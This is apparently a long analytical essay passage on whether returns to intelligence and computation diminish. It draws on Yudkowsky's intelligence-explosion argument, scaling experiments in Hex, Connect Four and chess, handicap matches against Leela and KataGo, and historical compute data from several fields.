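In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky discussed the steepness of returns, starting from a sceptical view close to the argument from games. On this view, most search spaces are exponentially large, so exponentially greater investment brings only linear gains. He accepted that chess fits this pattern and then listed cases that don't. Intel's spending on research and factories had grown exponentially, but the speed of its chips had also grown exponentially and had doubled in less time. Human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He counted science in the sceptic's favour, because he suspected that exponentially growing investment had produced a roughly constant amount of progress each year.

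He concluded that no single law governs returns to intelligence, and that forecasters should model the causes of each curve instead of choosing a favourite. This undermines any inference from chess alone or from computer chips alone. Part of the contrast between the two comes from the choice of scale, because chip speed is measured on a linear scale and Elo ratings on a logarithmic one.

### Problems with a known limit

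A single research problem can have a best possible result, as games do. One example is sorting a list by comparing pairs of items, using as few comparisons as possible. A list of n items can be in n! different orders, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. Each comparison has two possible answers, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. A method that works on every list therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is close to n log₂ n for long lists.

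Sorting a thousand items takes at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than 8,977, so no later researcher, however intelligent, could reduce that maximum by more than 5%.

The limit applies only to methods that work by comparing items. If the items are whole numbers from 1 to 100, a program can count how often each number occurs and write out the sorted list without comparing any of them. For long lists, this takes far fewer steps. Changing the statement of the problem removed the limit, just as a real chess player can look beyond the board, but a new limit replaced it because any method must at least read the whole list. Other problems, such as matrix multiplication, have a wide gap between the best known method and the best proven limit.

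Physics similarly limits research done on computers. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which depends on temperature. Yudkowsky calculated that the brain's 20 watts is enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at room temperature. He estimated that the brain's connections activate about 10¹⁴ times a second. A machine using the same power could therefore think a million times faster and still erase around a hundred bits for each activation. A limit that far away would hardly affect the first few decades of progress. He also expected an AI improving its own code to eventually "hit a ceiling", but still thought an intelligence explosion likely. His forecast requires only that the ceiling be far above human level.

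Critics can reply that the supply of problems is endless even if each problem has a limit. Suppose every problem is worth at most 1, and each attempt achieves a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of a million attempts at the same problem would be worth about 0.999999 on average, while one attempt at each of a million problems would yield about 500,000 in total. The reply is therefore correct about total output, which has no ceiling as long as new problems of equal value keep turning up.

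By comparison, a perfect researcher, who finds the best solution to every problem on the first attempt, collects a million, which is only twice as much. The endless supply of problems removes the limit on how much research can achieve, but there is still a limit on how much better one researcher can be than another. That limit depends on how far ordinary attempts fall short of the best solution. If the average attempt achieved a thousandth of what was possible, a perfect researcher would be a thousand times as productive.

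A better researcher could exceed this limit by choosing more valuable problems. If the values of problems follow a power law, choosing a problem is itself a search, with no ceiling on the value of what it can find. The reply is therefore strongest for open-ended research, where choosing the question is part of the work. It relies heavily on research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and at learning from their results. It helps little with fixed-objective problems such as sorting.

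Whether researchers keep finding valuable problems is an empirical question. Jones cites a study of American patents in which the share based on new combinations of existing technologies rose from 50% in the nineteenth century to more than 75% in recent decades. More than 80% of all technologies ever developed still contribute to new patents. New combinations have evidently not run out, but patent counts don't measure their value. The economist Teng asks whether an expanding set of recombinations sustains progress or slows it by crowding out fundamentally new ideas. Economists have also measured falling research productivity in many fields, which would be surprising if researchers could always move to new problems as good as the old ones.

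### Results that improve the researcher

Just as research results can make researchers better at research, AlphaZero's games against itself improved its play. But those games improved nothing else, while a better method of training AI might help with every later research project.

*Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on Kortum's model, shows how such feedback can sustain growth. If a fixed number of researchers keep drawing ideas from the same Pareto distribution, new records become rarer and the growth rate falls towards zero. With α = 2, doubling the value of the best idea requires quadrupling the total number of ideas drawn. If researchers instead learn from what they find, so that the whole distribution improves in proportion to the best idea so far, records keep arriving at a constant rate and the same number of researchers produces steady exponential growth.

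This result requires the distribution to improve in full proportion to the best idea. If it improved only with the square root of the best idea, the growth rate would still fall. With α = 2, the best idea would rise in proportion to time instead of the square root of time, which is faster but far from exponential. Human scientists have always learned from earlier discoveries, so the history of research already includes this kind of feedback.

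AI could add another kind, because results could raise the researchers' ability as well as their knowledge. Yudkowsky stresses that people have made all technological progress so far with brains of essentially the same design. To illustrate the difference, he imagines that human engineers double the speed of computer chips every 18 months, and that programs running on those chips then replace them. The next doubling would take 18 months, the one after it 9, and the one after that 4.5, so the whole infinite series would end after 36 months. He expected research to go substantially faster, though he didn't believe these figures as a forecast.

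The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each took twice as much as the last, the extra difficulty would cancel the extra speed and every doubling would take 18 months. If each took four times as much, the doublings would take 18, 36 and then 72 months, and progress would slow despite the feedback.

Logarithmic returns weaken feedback even more. In the sceptical case that Yudkowsky describes, an AI that does w units of work on improving itself gains only log(w). Suppose that an AI does a million units of work in its first year, and that its speed in each later year is the base-10 logarithm of the previous year's work. It becomes 6 times as fast in the second year, about 6.8 times as fast in the third, and then hardly improves. If its speed were instead the square root of the previous year's work, it would become 1,000 times as fast in the second year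 and more than 31,000 times as fast in the third, and would eventually approach a million times its original speed. The same feedback loop eventually adds about 14% to the first year's gain when returns are logarithmic, but multiplies that gain by about a thousand when they follow a square root.

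## Experiments that give game programs more computation

Hardware and software for computer chess improved together. Experimenters can separate their effects by keeping the program the same and varying only its computation. If the game comes in several sizes, they can also enlarge it to see how the ceiling on performance changes.

### A game without draws

Andy Jones (2021) did both with the board game Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. (He is not the economist Jones who compared ideas to recipes.) In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each player owns two opposite sides, and the first to join them with a chain of tokens wins.

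Hex can't end in a draw. On a full board, we can think of Black's tokens as water and White's as land. Either water connects Black's two sides, or land blocks it, and land that blocks all the water must connect White's two sides. On a board of squares, both players could fail to connect, because four squares meet at each corner and two diagonal lines can block each other there. This can't happen in Hex because only three hexagons meet at a corner, so at least two of them have the same colour, and those two share an edge.

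With perfect play, whoever moves first wins. Jones therefore had each program play both colours equally often, so two perfect players would each score half the points.

He used the AlphaZero method of learning through self-play to train about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying their size and the length of training, and saved 2,800 snapshots. Snapshots for the same board played 1,024 games against each other. He also matched the best ones against MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. He set MoHex's rating to zero, so the other ratings show how far each program falls short of perfect play. His best programs played as well as MoHex.

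### Where the curves level off

For each board size, Jones plotted the best rating that any network reached with a given amount of training computation. The curve starts flat at the level of random play, climbs by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computation, and flattens again at zero, the rating of perfect play. The computation needed for perfect play rises about sevenfold with each step in board size.

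The formula he fitted to these curves also shows what a particular tenfold increase achieves on each board.

| Board | Operations needed for perfect play | Rating after 10¹⁴ operations | Rating after 10¹⁵ operations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6×6 | 4.9 × 10¹³ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7×7 | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | −270 | 0 | 270 |
| 8×8 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | −700 | −190 | 510 |
| 9×9 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | −1,130 | −620 | 510 |

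The same extra computation adds 510 points on the 9×9 board, where play is still far from the ceiling, but none on the 6×6 board.

The logarithmic climb and the ceiling are therefore separate features of the curve. On the 9×9 board, the climb continues through more than a thousandfold increase in computation. Someone who saw only the middle of it could measure the slope accurately and still not know whether perfect play would take ten times or a thousand times as much computation. So the argument from games to research can't use logarithmic returns as evidence that a ceiling is near.

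The ceiling also doesn't depend on draws. Hex has no draws, but its ratings still have a maximum because, as in chess, even a random player very occasionally plays a perfect game. By contrast, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) suggests that strength in a game without draws could rise without limit, because a player might beat some fixed opponent more and more reliably.

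Enlarging the board raises the ceiling relative to random play. The fitted gap between random and perfect play is about 240 points on the 3×3 board and nearly 1,900 on the 9×9 board, or about 270 more for each step. (Jones gives 500 a step in his text, but that fits neither his formula nor the 2,000-point gap he reports for the largest board.)

The formula assumes the same slope on every board, so fitting it can't prove that the slopes are equal. But the assumption seems reasonable, because a formula fitted only to the smaller boards predicted the curves for the larger ones well. A more serious limitation is that no human players took part, so the experiment measures how far the ceiling is above random play but not how far it is above the best humans.

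### The best of many tries

Jones noticed that a program with twice its opponent's computation wins roughly two games in three. The same happens in a lottery where each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the player with two draws wins two times in three.

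Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, prove in general that the best of n independent tries beats the best of m with probability n/(n + m) if ties never happen. The odds are n to m, so making ten times as many tries always adds exactly 400 Elo points.

Going from a thousand tries to a million adds 1,200 Elo points under every distribution in the economists' models of research. The best idea barely improves if values are uniform, but becomes about thirty times as valuable if they follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2. A straight line on an Elo chart therefore doesn't show how much the extra tries are worth.

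Elo ratings can be calculated without a game. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) rates programs that each perform a task alone by comparing their results as if they had played each other. It then fits a straight line to the ratings as a function of the logarithm of computation.

It isn't clear that Hex programs work like a lottery. Jones treated the resemblance as a coincidence pending evidence from other games, and his measured slope is nearer 500 than the lottery's 400. Hex also has a best way to play, which the lottery lacks. Two players can both reach it exactly, and after that neither can gain on the other.

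### Connect Four, Pentago and Oware

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) applied the AlphaZero method to two games that differ greatly in the number of available moves. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into an upright grid and try to line up four, with at most seven possible moves per turn. In Pentago, players try to line up five and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board, which allows up to 288 moves.

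Despite this difference, strength grew at the same rate in both games, by about 220 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training computation. That is close to the 242 points in the historical chess data, but less than half the figure for Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex differs, but suggest that the game or the network design may be the cause. We evidently can't predict from a game's rules how quickly strength will grow with computation.

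In both Connect Four and Pentago, ratings rose in a straight line and stopped rising only near perfect play. Neumann and Gros compared their Connect Four networks with a program that solves the game, and the largest came within ten rating points of it. For Pentago, they built a nearly perfect opponent by giving their best program ten times as much search and a database of perfect moves for the first half of the game.

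Oware, an African game of moving seeds between pits, shows why such checks matter. The largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones, and Neumann and Gros at first suspected that the format in which the networks received the board was the cause. Their 2024 paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found the same reversal in checkers. It also showed that Oware programs trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the earlier programs had not been near the ceiling.

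Their new explanation is that many lines of play in these two games lead to the same few endgame positions, so those positions appear very often in training. The larger networks got better at them and worse at the earlier positions that decide games. A flaw in the training method can therefore make a rating curve flatten or even fall.

### Chess programs that search deeper

Older experiments on chess varied the amount of search during play instead of the amount of training. The two are partly interchangeable. Jones found that in 9×9 Hex, a program given ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search during play to be equally strong.

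In 1982 Ken Thompson matched his chess machine Belle against copies of itself that looked one ply (one move by one player) further ahead. Each extra ply multiplies the work, so even a constant gain per ply means logarithmic returns to computation. The researchers who ran these experiments used "diminishing returns" to mean that the gain itself shrinks from one ply to the next.

Belle showed no such decline, gaining an average of 246 Elo points per ply at depths from three to eight. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) contrasts results like these with Othello and checkers, where each extra ply helped less than the last. It argues that chess has diminishing returns too, but that programs searching up to nine plies make so many errors that a copy searching deeper can still exploit many of them. *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing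 Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) also calls the steady gains reported for chess misleading. The explanation based on errors would fit the pattern in Hex, where programs far from perfect play keep gaining at a constant rate.

Heinz (2000) objected in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* that nobody had played enough games to tell. Thompson's matches had 20 games each, and a 75% score over 20 games is compatible with a true score of about 56% to 94%, or a rating lead of 40 to almost 480 points. Heinz ran matches of at least 1,050 games between copies of the commercial program Fritz 6. The last column of the table gives the rating lead calculated without draws.

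| Depth in plies | Wins for deeper copy | Draws | Losses | Rating lead | Lead without draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 | 250 |
| 7 v 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 | 301 |
| 8 v 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 | 257 |
| 9 v 8 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 | 240 |
| 10 v 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 | 243 |
| 11 v 10 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 | 231 |
| 12 v 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 | 191 |

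The gain from each extra ply shrinks as the search gets deeper. Heinz was 95% confident that the gain was smaller at 9 to 12 plies than at 6 to 8. Haworth recalculated the statistics in *Self-Play* and found stronger evidence of the decline.

However, draws account for much of the decline. The ordinary rating lead falls by 47% between the first match and the last, but the lead without draws falls by only 24%. The lead without draws barely changes from 8 v 7 to 11 v 10. Its drop in the final match may be partly chance, because only 500 of those games had a winner, which leaves a range of roughly 157 to 228 points for that lead.

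Leaving out draws doesn't solve the problem either, because the draws may themselves result from the ceiling. If chess is a draw with perfect play, programs should draw more often as they approach it. Chess has no perfect player to compare programs with, as Hex had in MoHex, so nobody can say how much of the decline comes from a nearby ceiling.

Another way to look for diminishing returns is to count how often deeper search changes a program's choice of move. According to Heinz, two chess programs still changed their choice in about 15% to 17% of positions with each additional ply, even at depths of 9 to 14 plies. Some of these changes may not have been improvements, and others may not have affected the result. Guid and Bratko (2007) used this kind of test on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the pattern of diminishing returns depends on how good the position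 is for the player and how well the program evaluates positions, so a result from one program is weak evidence about chess in general.

A recent experiment measured a gain per doubling of computation similar to that in the older ones. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) kept a trained network fixed and raised its search budget from 200 to 1,600 steps a move. The network's score against the same opponent rose from 32% to 75%. Over the upper part of the search range, the gain was about 81 Elo points per doubling, or 269 per tenfold increase. The range is too short to show where the gains would stop.

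### Larger games and more open ones

In an online discussion of what we can learn about superintelligence from chess programs, one reader suggested that chess may leave too little room for radically new ideas. Go is sometimes said to have a much larger space of strategies. The reader argued that if Go programs had found more that humans had missed than chess programs had, that might mean superintelligence becomes more powerful as the space of possibilities grows larger and more open.

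The experiments support part of this argument. On a larger Hex board, programs have more room to improve, and extra computation keeps helping for longer. But the experiments don't suggest that each tenfold increase in computation adds more points in a larger game. Pentago offers about forty times as many moves as Connect Four, yet a tenfold increase adds the same number of points in both.

The suggestion also concerns superhuman play, which these experiments don't measure. AlphaGo Zero leads people by more in Go than AlphaZero does in chess, which fits the suggestion, but frequent draws in chess may explain the difference. A better test would rate human experts and programs on the same scale at several board sizes and check whether the headroom above the experts grows with board size.

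Making a game larger also doesn't make it more open-ended. A 9×9 Hex board has far more positions than a 3×3 board, but the aim is still to connect two sides. An experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer to open-ended work. They gave fourteen problems with no known best solution, such as speeding up a program or packing shapes tightly, to four AI systems that write and run code. They rated the best solution each system had found after processing a given amount of text.

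Several of the four systems at first improved faster than the 400 points per tenfold increase in budget that independent attempts would bring. By the largest budgets, all four were improving more slowly than that when results were pooled across problems. The systems may have committed early to one approach and then failed to switch to another. On one packing problem, splitting the same budget among three fresh attempts scored 264 points higher than a single long attempt.

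A ceiling probably does not explain the slowdown. On a programming contest problem that Liu and colleagues reconstructed, the best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook AI systems that had levelled off. Liu and colleagues selected the humans from the top of the contest rankings, which favours people who improved late, so the comparison may exaggerate how steadily humans progress. It still shows that better solutions existed than the ones the AI systems found.

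Even these problems came with a scoring rule, and no contestant could gain by working on a different problem. The game experiments vary the size of a closed game, but none of the experiments varies whether the goal is fixed. An experiment that did would give the same systems the same computation in two conditions, one with a set problem and one where they choose their own. The experimenter would then have to compare the value of answers to different questions, and Elo ratings can't be used for that because they only rank attempts at the same task.

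## Matches played at a handicap

Chess players of very different strengths often play at odds, which means that the stronger player starts with fewer pieces. This makes for a better game and makes gains in the stronger player's ability easier to measure. Without odds, Carlsen should score only about 2% against Stockfish. If Stockfish gained 100 rating points, his score would fall to 1.2%, and it would take more than a thousand games to detect the change. But if removing one of Stockfish's pieces makes the match even, the same gain raises its score from 50% to 64%, a change that a hundred games would usually be enough to detect.

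Handicap games also test a player's skill at provoking mistakes, which perfect play does not require. A player who starts without a knight would almost certainly lose to a perfect opponent, although nobody has proved it. In a lost position, no move can make the value worse, so every legal move counts as perfect play, and the player can win or draw only if the opponent errs.

### A queen against Stockfish

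In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger titotal reported on games against Stockfish 14 with various handicaps. An online calculator estimated titotal's rating at about 1100, compared with 3549 for the program. In an even game, this gap would give titotal about a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning.

With an extra queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. The method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1), titotal began with 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30. Once both sides had exchanged their bishops and knights, the count was 27 to 18, which raised titotal's advantage from 30% to 50% and left Stockfish with few pieces to set traps.

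Smaller handicaps were much harder for titotal. When Stockfish played without its bishops, each side won two of the first four games. At rook odds, titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one and needed about 30 more to win one. An extra rook sits in the corner during the opening, so titotal in effect started on equal terms with Stockfish. At knight odds, titotal lost every game.

titotal was writing about a possible conflict between people and AI, and concluded that a large enough imbalance of resources defeats any level of intelligence. The post conceded that chess can't show how large the imbalance would have to be outside chess.

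Readers replied that Stockfish was the wrong opponent for this test. It chooses moves by assuming the other side will find the best reply, which works well in an even game. In a lost position, it tends to pick the move that would hold out longest against perfect play, even if that move makes the win easy for a person to find. One reader had noticed that in lost endgames Stockfish's king often flees to delay checkmate, leaving its other pieces undefended. Stockfish's developers also test it on ordinary games, where it never starts without a queen.

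Human experts already did better. Another reader pointed out that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura had reached a rating of about 2500 on a chess website while giving up his queen early in every game. titotal had suspected that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at this task by setting traps that a particular opponent was likely to miss.

### Programs built for lost positions

Volunteers have since built programs for odds chess from Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. They first used ordinary Leela networks with a setting called Contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), play deteriorated quickly as they removed more pieces. The problem was worst without bishops, because the network seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishops were still there.

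The developers next adjusted the networks using games in which the original version played at knight odds against an engine that imitates strong human players (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). A network trained this way learns which positions people mishandle. In an unofficial match at knight odds, with 15 minutes a game plus 10 seconds a move, the adjusted network won 14 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, drew two and lost two. An earlier program, Komodo Dragon, had won 3 of 21 knight-odds games against grandmasters and lost 10.

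The remaining problem was that ordinary search treats both players alike. Leela explores a tree of moves and replies, visiting the most promising branches most often. The longer it searches, the more often it finds the opponent's best defence to a trap and abandons the trap. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changed how the search handles the opponent's turns. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the search freezes the proportions in which it has tried the possible replies and samples from them from then on. The simulated opponent keeps making the mistakes of a shallow search while the program searches its own moves more deeply.

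Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

With ordinary search, the extra computation eventually made the results worse because the search relied on a mistaken model of the opponent, so the decline doesn't indicate a ceiling. With the new search, the results kept improving. If we treat the win percentages as scores, the Elo formula gives a gain of about 165 points per tenfold increase in computation over the first step and 147 over the second. Returns were roughly logarithmic, as in even games, but three measurements are too few to show where they would stop.

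By December 2024, before the new search, Leela was performing at a rating of 2000 to 2700 in online games at queen odds, depending on the time limit. titotal's result suggests a rating near 1200 for Stockfish, since titotal was rated 1600 on the same website for games of moderate length, and winning 90% of the points suggests an opponent about 380 points weaker. Ten games give only a rough estimate, but the difference of at least 800 points between the two engines is too large to be chance, so titotal had mostly measured how badly Stockfish plays without a queen.

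### A rook down in Jerusalem

Most odds games are short online games with nothing at stake. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes a stricter test, held on 29 November 2025. Nineteen strong players met at a chess club and played for prize money, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. They played on real boards and entered their moves online. Leela played at blitz speed on home computers, one of which ran up to 12 games at once.

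Of the 38 games, 31 were at rook odds. Leela won 18 of these, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, so this score gave it a performance rating of 2321 (the rating at which a player would be expected to score the same against them). FIDE, the international chess federation, gives the title of FIDE Master to players who reach 2300. Against the nine titled players, Leela won 9 games, drew 5 and lost 3, a performance rating of 2417.

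Leela performed better against stronger players because they play on where weaker players accept an early draw. It often allows such a draw when the opening goes badly, because the developers set it to assume an opponent good enough to score half the points at the given odds.

Every player who beat Leela at rook odds had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90–92%. Most losses came in complicated positions where the human eventually overlooked something, often when short of time.

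With only 31 games, chance alone could put the performance rating anywhere from about 2220 to 2460. The human ratings are also uncertain, because 12 of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise. The samples at other handicaps were very small. Leela won both games at knight odds, one of them against the highest-rated player. Without either knight, it won one game, drew three and lost one, and one of the draws was due to a computer crash.

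### Grandmasters in blitz

The same rook-odds program performed far better in blitz. In games against identified grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds a move, it won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. The grandmasters' average rating was 2714, which gives the program a performance rating of 2909, nearly 600 points above the Jerusalem figure. The program plays quickly at either time limit, so the difference arises because people play better when they have time to think.

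The table shows the other main results. In the queen-for-knight match, Leela played without its queen and its opponent without a knight.

| Opponent | Date | Handicap | Time limit | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | March 2024 | Knight | Rapid and blitz | 3–7 |
| Awonder Liang | 2024 | Knight | Rapid and blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | Knight | 60 min + 30 s a move | 3.5–4.5 |
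| Fabiano Caruana | January 2025 | Knight | 3 min + 2 s a move | 8.5–0.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | May 2025 | Knight | 3 min + 2 s a move | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Mid-2025 | Rook | 3 min + 2 s a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Jeffery Xiong | March 2026 | Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s a move | 14–20 |

The Vietnamese news report *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* (VnExpress) attributes the change between the first two results to the switch from ordinary software to software built for odds games. Two matches against different players are weak evidence for this explanation, but Lenderman's heavy defeat also supports it.

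Benjamin, a former US champion who was then 60, won his first two games by locking the pawns together, which creates a kind of position that programs have long played poorly. After the first day, the developers raised Leela's search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 positions a move, and Leela didn't lose again. Kaufman, a grandmaster and programmer, said in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that this might be a coincidence.

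Nakamura won one of his 16 games at knight odds and drew two. That was well above average, as other top-50 players had scored only 4% in 80 games, without a win (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Rook odds helped him less than he expected. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he won two games, drew five and lost seven, even though he had White in eight of the 14 games. He also drew a match at queen odds in bullet chess, a faster format.

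In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games at queen-for-knight odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) says Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 or so games, when players had three minutes and no extra time per move. Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Xiong, who has a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, won the prize after a losing first day. He said practice against the queen-odds program had helped.

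A challenge at two-knight odds followed, with three minutes and no time added per move. The prize would go to the first player with at least ten wins and more wins than losses. Kaufman expected that winning the prize would probably take a player of Xiong's class, although an International Master had recently beaten the program convincingly in test games with a second added per move.

### What each handicap is worth

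After the Jerusalem event, Kaufman estimated the value of each missing piece in units of the pawn in front of the king's bishop. He put a knight at 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 or slightly more, and a queen at 8. The familiar value of 5 for a rook applies to endgames, since rooks are of little use at the start of a game. This is why Nakamura gained less than he expected from the larger handicap.

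Kaufman also estimated the rating a person needs to score half the points against Leela in classical games, which have a long time limit. He put it at about 2600 at knight odds, the level of a strong grandmaster, and about 2400 at rook odds, the level of an International Master. Both figures rise by about 100 with half the starting time. At two-knight odds, he suspects the figure for an established adult player is closer to 2000, although Leela's performance in Jerusalem at those odds was only 1743.

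The value of an extra piece also rises with the players' skill. In a comment that titotal quotes, Kaufman put an extra knight at around 1,000 Elo points when the weaker player is near International Master level. Kaufman, then rated about 2400, could give a knight to an 1800-rated player and have an even match, so the knight was worth about 600 points at that level. An 1800-rated player could give one to a 1400-rated player, a difference of 400 points, and for an average eight-year-old the advantage is perhaps 50 points. Weak players soon lose a piece by mistake, so they gain little from starting with an extra one.

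These estimates allow a rough check on how much better than people a program can play. If Leela is even with a 2600-rated player at knight odds in classical chess, and the knight is worth 1,000 points, then Leela plays an even game like someone rated 3600. That is no higher than the usual ratings for the best programs. The blitz results suggest a higher rating. If grandmasters rated about 2700 score 4% at knight odds, Leela is performing at about 3250 without the knight and perhaps 4250 with it. That would be above every ceiling that Regan, Felten and Friedel proposed, though their estimates weren't for blitz. The calculation assumes that a knight is worth the same in blitz as in slow chess, and the same to Leela as to a person, but nobody has shown either.

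Kaufman has a stake in the project. He runs the programs on his home computers, writes their opening moves, adjusts their settings and chooses which networks to use. He is also the main source for the results, though the games are public, so others can check them. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* graphs results at many handicaps and suggests that they overstate Leela's strength. People who start winning tend to stop or move to harder odds, while people who keep losing are intrigued and keep playing. Many also copy the program's fast pace and play worse than usual. Its writer guessed that these effects inflate Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points.

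In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Whittington (2026) objected that blitz proves nothing, because people who are short of time blunder even without a clever opponent. Kaufman replied that prizes attract strong players to blitz more easily than to slow games, and that cheating is harder to detect in slow games. But he agreed that a performance rating from blitz would fall by several hundred points at long time limits. The Jerusalem result is therefore a better guide to what careful experts can do, while blitz results are a better guide to how people fare when they must decide quickly.

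### Handicap stones in Go

Go has a finer set of handicaps than chess. The weaker player starts with two or more stones on the board, and each extra stone is a small addition to a game that may last more than 200 moves. Before programs surpassed them, professionals commonly guessed that they would need three or four stones for an even game against a perfect player.

In January 2018 Ke Jie, one of the world's best Go players, lost to Tencent's program Fine Art despite a two-stone handicap in his favor. One player with experience of KataGo, a strong open-source program, estimates that on consumer hardware it can give the best professionals three or four stones and have an even game. A long series of serious matches would be better evidence than this personal estimate.

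If the estimate is right, programs already give as many stones as professionals once expected to need against perfect play. Either today's programs have almost nothing left to gain against people, or the professionals underestimated how far they were from perfect play. The second seems more likely, because KataGo has had little of the specialised training that changed odds chess. Its main developer explains that in some training games one side gets up to eight times as much search as the other, and both sides are given this information. Some games also begin with handicap stones. Because the same network plays both sides, the weaker side soon learns to avoid any trick that works too well for the stronger side, which leaves the network with general ways of making a position difficult.

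### Skill, material and mistakes

Games without a handicap had understated how far programs could surpass people in practice. According to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, Komodo beat Nakamura in 2020 after giving him a handicap of two pawns, and Leela beat him in 2025 after giving him a knight and then a rook. The time limits may have differed, but hardly anyone would have expected such a change from ratings in games without a handicap, since Stockfish's gains had slowed. Kaufman expects programs for handicap chess to keep improving much faster than programs for standard chess.

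Chess programs still have room to improve, because they misjudge some positions that a beginner can understand, such as blocked positions where neither side can make progress and extra pieces are useless. After the match with Nakamura, an online player rated about 2080 played 14 blitz games against the rook-odds program. He drew five by closing the position and moving his king back and forth, and lost the other nine.

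But titotal's general claim also holds, because a large enough material advantage beats even Leela. One commenter who had played only about 15 ordinary games in their life beat it within ten attempts when it had no bishops or knights, by exchanging pieces and avoiding mistakes. No program could score at all from a lost position against a perfect opponent. The highest score a program can reach in odds chess therefore depends on how often its opponent errs, and it falls as people get more time to think.

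People disagree about how much of Leela's advantage comes from exploiting human weaknesses. One forum member thought that avoiding exchanges worked well against people but probably less well against other programs. Kaufman disagreed, arguing that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4 against any opponent. In his tests, the odds programs did far better than normal engines against programs trained on human games. He thought the advantage was probably smaller against traditional engines but still clear.

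Leela can score from a lost position only if its opponent makes a mistake, but in most research, such as the study of a chemical reaction, there is no opponent to make one. Scientists do compete for priority and funding, but outwitting a rival doesn't add to knowledge. The part of Leela's gain that comes from provoking errors is therefore a poor guide to the returns to researcher quality.

The method may be more useful than the results. A handicap shows how much of a resource a difference in skill is worth, without requiring a scale for the value of the outcome. The blogger Scott Alexander has used handicaps in a similar way to estimate the room for improvement in forecasting. In research, one could give the better of two researchers less computing power or fewer assistants until both produce equally good results. If a researcher with a tenth of the computing power matched a colleague's results,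 the researcher's extra skill would be worth a tenfold increase in computation on that problem, whether or not returns to computation were logarithmic.

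## Historical data on returns in games and in other fields

Handicap matches express a difference in skill as an amount of some resource. Historical records allow a rougher version of this comparison for computing power, in practical work as well as games. Thompson and colleagues gathered such records for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In each field they plotted performance against the logarithm of computing power and fitted a straight line.

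| Field | Observations | Gain per tenfold increase in computing power | Variation the line accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature three days ahead | 22 | Error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100 | 87% |
| Oil drilling by BP | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

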